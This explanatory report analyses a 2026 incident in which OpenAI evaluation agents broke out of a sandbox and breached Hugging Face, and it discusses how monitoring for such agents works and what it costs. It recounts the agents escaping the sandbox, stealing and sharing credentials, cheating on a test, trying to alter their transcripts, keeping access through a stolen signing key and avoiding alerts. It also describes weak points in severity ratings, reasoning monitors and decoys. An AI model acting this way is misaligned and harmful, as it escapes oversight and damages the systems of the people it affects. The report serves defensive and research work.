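Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a security vendor's summary, shows why analysts needed to connect separate events. On 11 July a data-processing job queried the cluster's control plane, an outside address used the company's cloud credentials, containers with unusual privileges started, and a new device joined the private network. An administrator or a faulty program might account for any one of these events, but they become alarming when an analyst can trace them all to the same compromised machines.

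In its technical timeline of 27 July, Hugging Face says its defenders had to correlate "thousands of low-signal events across several systems" while the agent kept testing new paths. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes this passage. SANS, which trains security staff, likewise says the early probes were each too weak to escalate on their own.

According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, several layers of security tools produced signals, including runtime monitoring and the SIEM. But the alerts' severity ratings stayed too low, so nobody had a complete picture while the attack was running. This is consistent with Hugging Face's statement that correlation exposed the intrusion, if the correlation came late.

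Hugging Face's disclosure, published on a Thursday, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", but the agents had entered on the previous Saturday. OpenAI says the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator access in several clusters in under 13 hours. Anyone who first saw a serious alert on Monday was too late to contain the attack. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. The change doesn't help if the system rates a serious signal too low, because low-severity alerts still page nobody.

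Some of the evidence needed little correlation. Intelliway reports that Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations on its credential store and that the agents enrolled devices in the private network 181 times under random names. Either count alone might have justified a higher severity rating. But according to noze, the enrolments used a key intended for build automation. Build systems often create short-lived machines, so even a burst of new devices could have looked routine.

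Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent made every destructive cloud request in a mode that only simulates the result. A rule triggered only by actual damage would therefore not have detected them.

Identifying the attacker took longer still. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not which model was behind it. OpenAI's alert of 19 July concerned its agents' attack on its own infrastructure, which had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. While investigating, OpenAI found the credentials and contacted Hugging Face. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on an OpenAI talk, the company discovered its responsibility when it asked for the credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server.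 If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's own systems, the two companies might have taken much longer to compare their evidence.

### How Hugging Face rebuilt 17,600 actions

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is the company's technical account. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reprints its summary, which explains the reconstruction:

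1. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had taken over and used as a base.
2. Its staff matched the entries in those logs to shell commands and to answers the agents had submitted to the test.
3. They compared these actions with Hugging Face's own logs, particularly those from its data-processing nodes, containers and programming interface.
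4. They used open-weight models, mainly GLM-5.2, to decode most of the material that the agents had encrypted.

The result was about 17,600 actions in roughly 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face's animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613 actions.

This reconstruction was not wholly independent of the agents, because they had administrator rights on the outside machine and could have edited its logs. Some agents in the same incident were trying to alter their transcripts. There is no sign that the agents changed these logs, and they had little reason to expect Hugging Face to read them.

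According to noze's daily totals, about 4,900 actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Most of these are known only from the recovered agent logs, because Hugging Face had no sensor on the outside machine. The company could check the remaining 12,700 against its platform logs where they touched its systems, but the summary does not include the number that matched.

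Investigators also needed the agents' logs to interpret the independent records. Much of the agents' traffic was already in Hugging Face's logs, but it was encoded. According to noze, a plain search found only a quarter of the exposed secrets that the team eventually recovered. Intelliway says the decoding key was in the agents' own logs. An investigator can therefore have a complete, unaltered log and still learn little from it about what left the company.

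Some of the most important findings do not depend on the agents' logs. noze says that network flow records ruled out a bulk copy of an internal database, and that Hugging Face's published packages still matched their expected hashes. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, an analysis by the outside security company HiddenLayer, uses more than 500 files that the agents left in public repositories. The agents made those files too, but as working material, not as an account of their conduct.

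OpenAI's records offer another check, and the two companies' times do not always agree. Hugging Face dates the first administrator-level command on the outside machine to 04:01 UTC on 9 July, but the first administrator access OpenAI confirmed there was at 11:34. Each company may have had evidence that the other lacked, or they may have used different standards to confirm access. Dubach recommends recording model actions, tool calls, identity events and network events on one clock, which would make such differences easier to resolve.

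One analyst spending two minutes on each cluster would have needed about 209 hours to review the logs. Hugging Face first tried commercial models over the internet, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands it needed to submit. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours. It says such work would usually take days. The company advises others to test a model they can run themselves before an incident.

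Automated analysis has its own risks because, according to SANS, the events were full of the agents' monologues and test code that resembled malware. SANS therefore prefers rebuilding machines from known-good copies to relying on a reconstructed attack path that may be partly imaginary.

### OpenAI's claim about reasoning monitors

OpenAI says its current reasoning monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach, which means before 04:38 on 10 July. The dates make this claim plausible, because by then the agents had reached the internet, restarted their message board and obtained administrator access to the virtual machine around a sandbox. They had not yet found the 14 working Hugging Face credentials, which one of them shared at 09:41 that morning. The monitors would therefore have had to react to the escape and the cheating, without any sign of an attack on Hugging Face.

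But OpenAI had already received an alert 14 days before the breach, and its staff had let the run continue. Paging staff earlier helps only if someone then stops the activity, so the more important change may be the new rule that staff pause an activity unless they can quickly show that the alert is false. The 27 June alert was genuine, so the new rule would have required responders to pause the run even though they knew roughly what had caused the alert.

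That rule applies to pages from the reasoning monitors. OpenAI is also writing an escalation framework that covers security signals, but the company would gain most from applying the same default when a supposedly isolated test runs a port sweep.

OpenAI does not say how often its monitors would have paged staff about other runs in the same weeks. A monitor that paged staff constantly would also have caught this incident, but staff might have learned to ignore its alerts. Hindsight may also have shaped the monitors, since OpenAI acknowledges that knowing what had happened improved its later searches for similar behaviour in old transcripts.

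OpenAI could test the claim by fixing the monitors' settings and replaying every training and evaluation run from May to July in order. An outside group would record each page sent to staff, including false alarms, without knowing which runs had led to the breach. This would show when staff would first have heard about the agents and how many other pages they would have had to handle by then.

### Host sensors and tripwires

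OpenAI's claim of one day's warning covers only reasoning monitors, but host sensors might have given a similar warning. On 9 July, at least 28 hours before the breach, an agent gained administrator access to the virtual machine around its sandbox. The host-level sensors that OpenAI is now adding are meant to detect this kind of privilege escalation.

Such a sensor would not have needed to interpret the agent's reasoning, but its event would have had to leave the machine in time, and someone would have had to treat it as serious. The network also produced a possible signal that night, when OpenAI's outbound controls refused an internet connection attempted by a second agent with the same access. The agent then found another way to connect. In its account, OpenAI mentions the refusal but no resulting alert.

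The company is also adding tripwires, which are decoys, such as fake credentials or servers, that no legitimate job needs. Any use of one is suspicious, so tripwires should cause few false alarms, and they avoid the severity problem that delayed Hugging Face. SANS recommends decoy credentials, package registries and clusters because agents cannot easily distinguish them from real ones.

Decoy credentials would have been a good tripwire for these agents, which collected credentials wherever they could find them, tested them and shared those that worked. The agents also communicated well, which could have limited the benefit. Wijk and colleagues describe agents warning newcomers away from information that might disqualify them, so an agent that recognised a decoy could have warned the others, although the first use of the decoy would still have set off the alert.

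Decoys are less useful against other kinds of misbehaviour. For example, a coding agent that wrote a single script to a start-up folder would never touch a decoy. A decoy file on a developer's laptop could also cause false alarms, because an agent may open many files while searching for a piece of code. A decoy credential would cause fewer, since an agent has no innocent reason to log in with it.

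A tripwire or a host sensor can also stop working without anyone noticing. OpenAI plans to run automated probes that regularly test whether its controls still work, which would detect some of these failures before an agent discovered them.

Neither measure would necessarily find the kind of foothold the agents left behind. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found a stolen signing key in the package server's storage and used it to make themselves administrators again. OpenAI notes that they did not need to keep a program running on the server, because they could generate new credentials whenever they wanted. An investigator who checked only start-up items and existing accounts would have missed this foothold. To find and remove it, investigators have to trace every secret the agents could have read and replace each one.

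### How far one incident generalises

The incident is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave because, as Dubach points out, it came from one unusual evaluation with capable models and reduced safeguards. OpenAI's figures support this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that using the harness and standing instructions from its ordinary products could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold.

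This case was also easier for a monitor than those most companies face. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 30,000, the 1,200 on the message board would be 4% of the total. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate and a 90% detection rate would then raise about one false alarm for every four true ones, compared with 1,100 false alarms for every true one in the earlier example, where misbehaviour was rare.

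The agents were also noisy. Hugging Face says most of their actions failed, and each failure was another chance to detect them. The public knows about this incident because several systems eventually raised alarms, so it can't be used to estimate how many quieter agents go unnoticed.

OpenAI's side of the incident is more relevant to companies running their own agents, because its agents had legitimate access to the network and the package server. All the OpenAI alerts in the table came from security or operational monitoring rather than the agents' transcripts, which supports the case for independent records. This does not show that such records are better than reasoning monitors, because OpenAI had focused those monitors on internal coding work and these runs provided no comparison. Since the alerts came from a port sweep, a failed server and calls to an identity service, they support monitoring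 networks and control planes as much as they support EDR.

Observers disagree about what kind of failure this was. OpenAI calls the intrusion the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking others without authorisation, and a critical shift for security. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, sees a failure of security operations. Horatau argues that OpenAI isolated its agents from one another but gave them all access to a shared component with a network connection, and that it should have assumed the sandbox would eventually fail.

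Both descriptions fit part of the evidence. The scale was new, and Hugging Face says it made ordinary weaknesses harder to defend. But the failure of the 27 June alert did not depend on the agents' speed or number. A tool reported suspicious activity, staff traced it to an approved agent, and the agent's job seemed to explain it. The same could happen at any company that lets a coding agent scan its network or manage its accounts.

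## What monitoring costs in computing, storage and staff time

A company deciding how much to monitor has to budget for staff as well as computers, as the 27 June alert at OpenAI showed. Sensors slow the work they monitor and lose events when a machine is busy. Their records take up storage and network capacity, and staff have to maintain the system and answer its alerts. Reducing one of these problems often makes another worse.

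### Slowdown

A sensor slows a program by running its own code whenever the program makes a system call that the sensor records. *eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich) describes a Linux recorder that uses eBPF to log about 80 kinds of system call. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) later tested the recorder with a different method. The table lists both results alongside those for the three sensors designed for AI agents.

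| Sensor and tester | Workload | Machine | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight, Zheng and colleagues | Three Claude Code tasks, three runs each | Linux server | 0.4% to 4.9% more time |
| AgentSight, Bao and colleagues | Three Claude Code tasks, five runs each | 4-core Xeon, 8 GB of memory | 1.7% to 4.5% more time |
| AgentLoupe, Bao and colleagues | The same three tasks | The same machine | 4.5% to 8.0% more time |
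| Agent-Warden, Cui and colleagues | 1,000 scripted cycles of starting programs and handling files | 16-core AMD; 8-core Arm | 0.2% to 1.1% more time on AMD, 3.5% on Arm |
| eAudit, Sekar and colleagues | Seven benchmarks | 12-core Intel i7 | 18% more time on average; 5.8% without three stress tests |
| eAudit, Houssel and colleagues | 50,000 web connections; 50,000 file writes | Virtual machine | 5.9% and 12% more processor time |

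The last column is not a fair way to rank the sensors, because an agent spends part of each task waiting for the model and the eAudit benchmarks included no such waiting. A sensor has little to record during the wait. If a 100-second task includes 90 seconds of waiting, a sensor that makes the other 10 seconds 50% slower adds only 5% to the total.

The reported cost also depends on what is measured. In Sekar and colleagues' tests, eAudit's logging program used only 3.1% as much processor time as the benchmarks, but the benchmarks took 18% longer. Some of the small figures are mostly noise. Agent-Warden's 0.2% came with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, and AgentLoupe with its label tracking turned off appeared to make one task 0.1% faster. The sensors also record different things. Agent-Warden, for example, omits network connections and the agent's traffic with its model.

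Comparisons on one machine are more informative. Bao and colleagues found that turning on label tracking added about 3 percentage points of overhead when the agent studied a code repository, 5 when it wrote code and 8 when it compiled software. Linking a delayed foothold to the agent that created it would add roughly that much overhead for a company.

Some designs move the monitoring work to a data processing unit, the separate processor that NVIDIA also uses for monitoring. *BlueGuard* (Orenbach, Ailabouni and colleagues) does this because existing tools for monitoring virtual machines either compete with them for processor time or perform poorly. DPUaudit, a similar design for audit logs, pulls events from the host. It slowed applications by 2.1% on average. These designs reduce the host's work, but the company has to buy and administer the extra hardware.

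### Events lost under load

A small slowdown may only mean that the sensor is missing events. For this reason, Houssel and colleagues call overhead figures misleading in isolation. They tested four tools that build a graph of system activity, and these lost 90 to 100% of events in most workloads. One, CamFlow, added 55% to processor time in the network test and still lost about 95% of the events. eAudit lost none, partly because it writes a plain stream of events and leaves building the graph for later.

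*Ellipsis* (2022) explains how the Linux audit framework loses events. The kernel queues each record and lets the monitored program continue while a background program empties the queue. If records arrive faster than the background program can remove them, the queue overflows. Because all processes share the queue, a busy software build can cause the loss of the only record showing that another process wrote to the start-up folder.

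A monitoring tool that cannot keep up with the events it records has to drop some of them or make programs wait. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023) measured dropped events with a script that generated large numbers of system calls. On 32-core machines, the monitoring tool Sysdig dropped more than 98% of events. The Linux audit framework dropped nearly all of them once the script reached 1% of its top speed. In Sekar and colleagues' tests, the audit framework lost no events, but it made two benchmarks take about five and eight times as long.

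Windows collectors can lose events too. In the tests for *Kellect* (2022), an existing collector called Sealighter lost data when a load-testing tool started many threads at once.

Resource isolation addresses the crowding by giving each process its own share of the recorder's capacity, so a flood of events from one process cannot displace another's. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* proposes a system, NoDrop, that does this. The record of a shell writing a start-up script would survive a flood of events from a build, because the shell and the build are different processes. Isolating only whole containers would protect other agents on the host, but the build could still displace the script's record if the build and the shell ran in the same container.

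eAudit instead reduces the work for each event. Queuing a record and waking the logging program takes about 3.7 microseconds on the 12-core machine. eAudit queues records in batches of 100 and wakes the logging program once every eight batches, which cuts the average to about 0.01 microseconds. It lost no events even at about 17 million system calls a second. But batching gives an attacker longer to erase records, so eAudit forwards the most important events immediately, such as program starts and privilege changes, and by default holds others for no more than about 16 milliseconds.

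### Storage and what filtering discards

As an illustration, suppose a company runs 1,000 sandboxes around the clock, each producing 500 events a second at 500 bytes an event:

1,000 × 500 × 500 bytes × 86,400 seconds = 21.6 terabytes a day

That is the volume before compression. Sending it to a central store would use a steady 2 gigabits a second of bandwidth, and storing 180 days of it would take about 3,900 terabytes.

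The result depends mainly on the event rate, and reported rates vary enormously. Sekar and colleagues reported that a three-minute run of a file benchmark produced 9 gigabytes of logs with Sysdig and 26 with the Linux audit framework. Even at a tenth of Sysdig's rate, one machine would produce more than 400 gigabytes a day, about 20 times as much as each sandbox in the example. But the agent sessions that King and colleagues recorded averaged only about 3,500 events. At 500 bytes an event, a company running 10,000 such sessions a day would store 17.5 gigabytes a day.

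More compact records save space without discarding events. Sekar and colleagues say that eAudit's log files are a tenth the size of other systems'. Filtering can save more space, but it discards evidence. Houssel and colleagues ran identical work in two containers and compared three ways of monitoring only one. In a test that started many programs, selecting the container before the sensor's code ran had an overhead of 0.45%, checking inside the sensor's code had 0.85%, and recording both containers and filtering afterwards had 1.66%. The last method also produced twice as many records.

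The filter that uses the fewest resources is also the hardest to undo. If an agent left a script in a folder that its container shared with another, the records would show the agent creating the script but not the other container running it.

A company could also filter by event type. If reads and writes on already open files and connections made up 90% of the events in the example, dropping them would cut the volume to about 2.2 terabytes a day. The remaining records would still show an agent opening a customer database and then connecting to an outside server, but not how much it read or sent.

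A compromise would be to keep the full records for a week and the filtered records for 180 days. This would take about 540 terabytes, a seventh of the full amount. But staff would have only a week to realise they needed the full records, and OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the breach at Hugging Face.

### The cost of reasoning monitors

Monitoring a model's reasoning uses a different and often more expensive resource, the computing used to run models (inference compute). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the typical overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", though OpenAI says this varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads. The company requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. For the more capable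 Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

OpenAI limits the computing that monitoring needs by working in stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI is paying for the monitoring itself instead of charging customers. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring.

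OpenAI's 20% is not directly comparable to AgentLoupe's 8%. If a model uses 1,000 hours of AI-chip time, monitoring at OpenAI's rate takes about 200 more. AgentLoupe's figure is extra time on a task, and its sensor runs on the ordinary processors of the agent's machine. An endpoint sensor is therefore probably much cheaper for most companies, unless they add a second model to read the traces, as AgentSight and AgentLoupe do. OpenAI's more expensive monitoring may give a warning before the agent acts. A company that rents a model through an online service usually cannot inspect the model's internal activity, so it would have to rely on the developer for that monitoring.

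### Staff time and triage by language models

For an endpoint sensor, staff time may cost more than computing. At the invented company with 10,000 sessions a day, a 1% false-alarm rate produced about 100 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take nearly 17 hours of analyst time a day, or more than two eight-hour shifts.

Triage by a language model could remove most of that work. If the model escalated 5.4% of alerts, the share in Intezer's data, analysts would spend less than an hour a day on those alerts. The model would be cheap to run because it would read only the sessions that triggered an alert, about 1% of the total. But if it wrongly closed a tenth of the true alerts, the company's detection rate would fall from 90% to 81%, and nobody would notice unless people also checked a sample of closed alerts.

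Urgent alerts take more staff time per alarm. OpenAI's highest-priority alerts page its safety, security and research teams. If one person from each team spent 30 minutes on a false alarm, one false alarm a day would take about 550 staff hours a year, not counting delays to any work the teams paused.

Staff also have to maintain the sensors. Houssel and colleagues reviewed eight research systems for tracing system activity and found that only one was still maintained. Two of the others need a modified Linux kernel. AgentLoupe works with an unmodified kernel, but staff have to attach its probes to the right encryption functions for each type of agent.

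Language models can save the most time after an intrusion, but hosted ones may refuse the work. They refused Hugging Face's requests because the providers' filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Hugging Face used its own machines instead, which also meant that the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company. It does not regard the refusals as an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it sent its feedback to the providers.

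A company that follows Hugging Face's advice to keep its own model ready has to pay for hardware it might need for forensics only once in several years. Using the same model for daily triage would spread that cost over more uses and let staff learn before an incident which kinds of evidence it handles badly.

### Privacy on developers' machines

Detailed monitoring of a laptop also records what its user does. Process and file events can reveal when a developer works, which programs they open and what their documents are called. AgentSight and AgentLoupe also capture the agent's decrypted traffic with its model. That traffic can contain source code, personal messages the developer pasted into a request, and passwords the agent read from a file, so the log store becomes a valuable target for attackers.

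AgentSight reduces the intrusion by passing on system events only from the agent and its child processes, so it misses a scheduled task that runs after the agent has exited. A company could run agents on separate virtual machines and record everything there. This would exclude the developer's other activity but still capture whatever the developer typed to the agent. The company could also store prompts separately and let analysts open them only to investigate a particular alert.

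### Measurements still missing

None of these tests measured the overhead of a commercial EDR sensor on a machine where agents do ordinary work. The tests of agent-specific tools come closest, but those of AgentSight and AgentLoupe covered only three short tasks each, and Agent-Warden's used a script that imitated an agent. Cui and colleagues did not measure separately how much of Agent-Warden's overhead came from recording events, updating its marks or building the graph. OpenAI's 20% figure also has no breakdown by stage or workload.

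A better test would record several hundred real agent tasks, then replay the model's replies with their original timing while the tools ran again on identical machines. Bao and colleagues note that an agent may make a different number of requests each time it does a task, and this can hide the sensor's effect. Replaying the replies would remove that variation. Researchers could run 1, 10 and 100 agents on each host and compare the results with no sensor, with a commercial EDR sensor and with an agent-specific one.

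For each set-up, testers would report the added task time, processor use, bytes stored per session and number of events in the busiest minute. They would also plant harmless marked events, such as a dummy script in a start-up folder, during the heaviest builds and count how many reached the central store. A company would have little reason to prefer a sensor that added 2% to task time but lost half of the marked events to one that added 6% and lost none.
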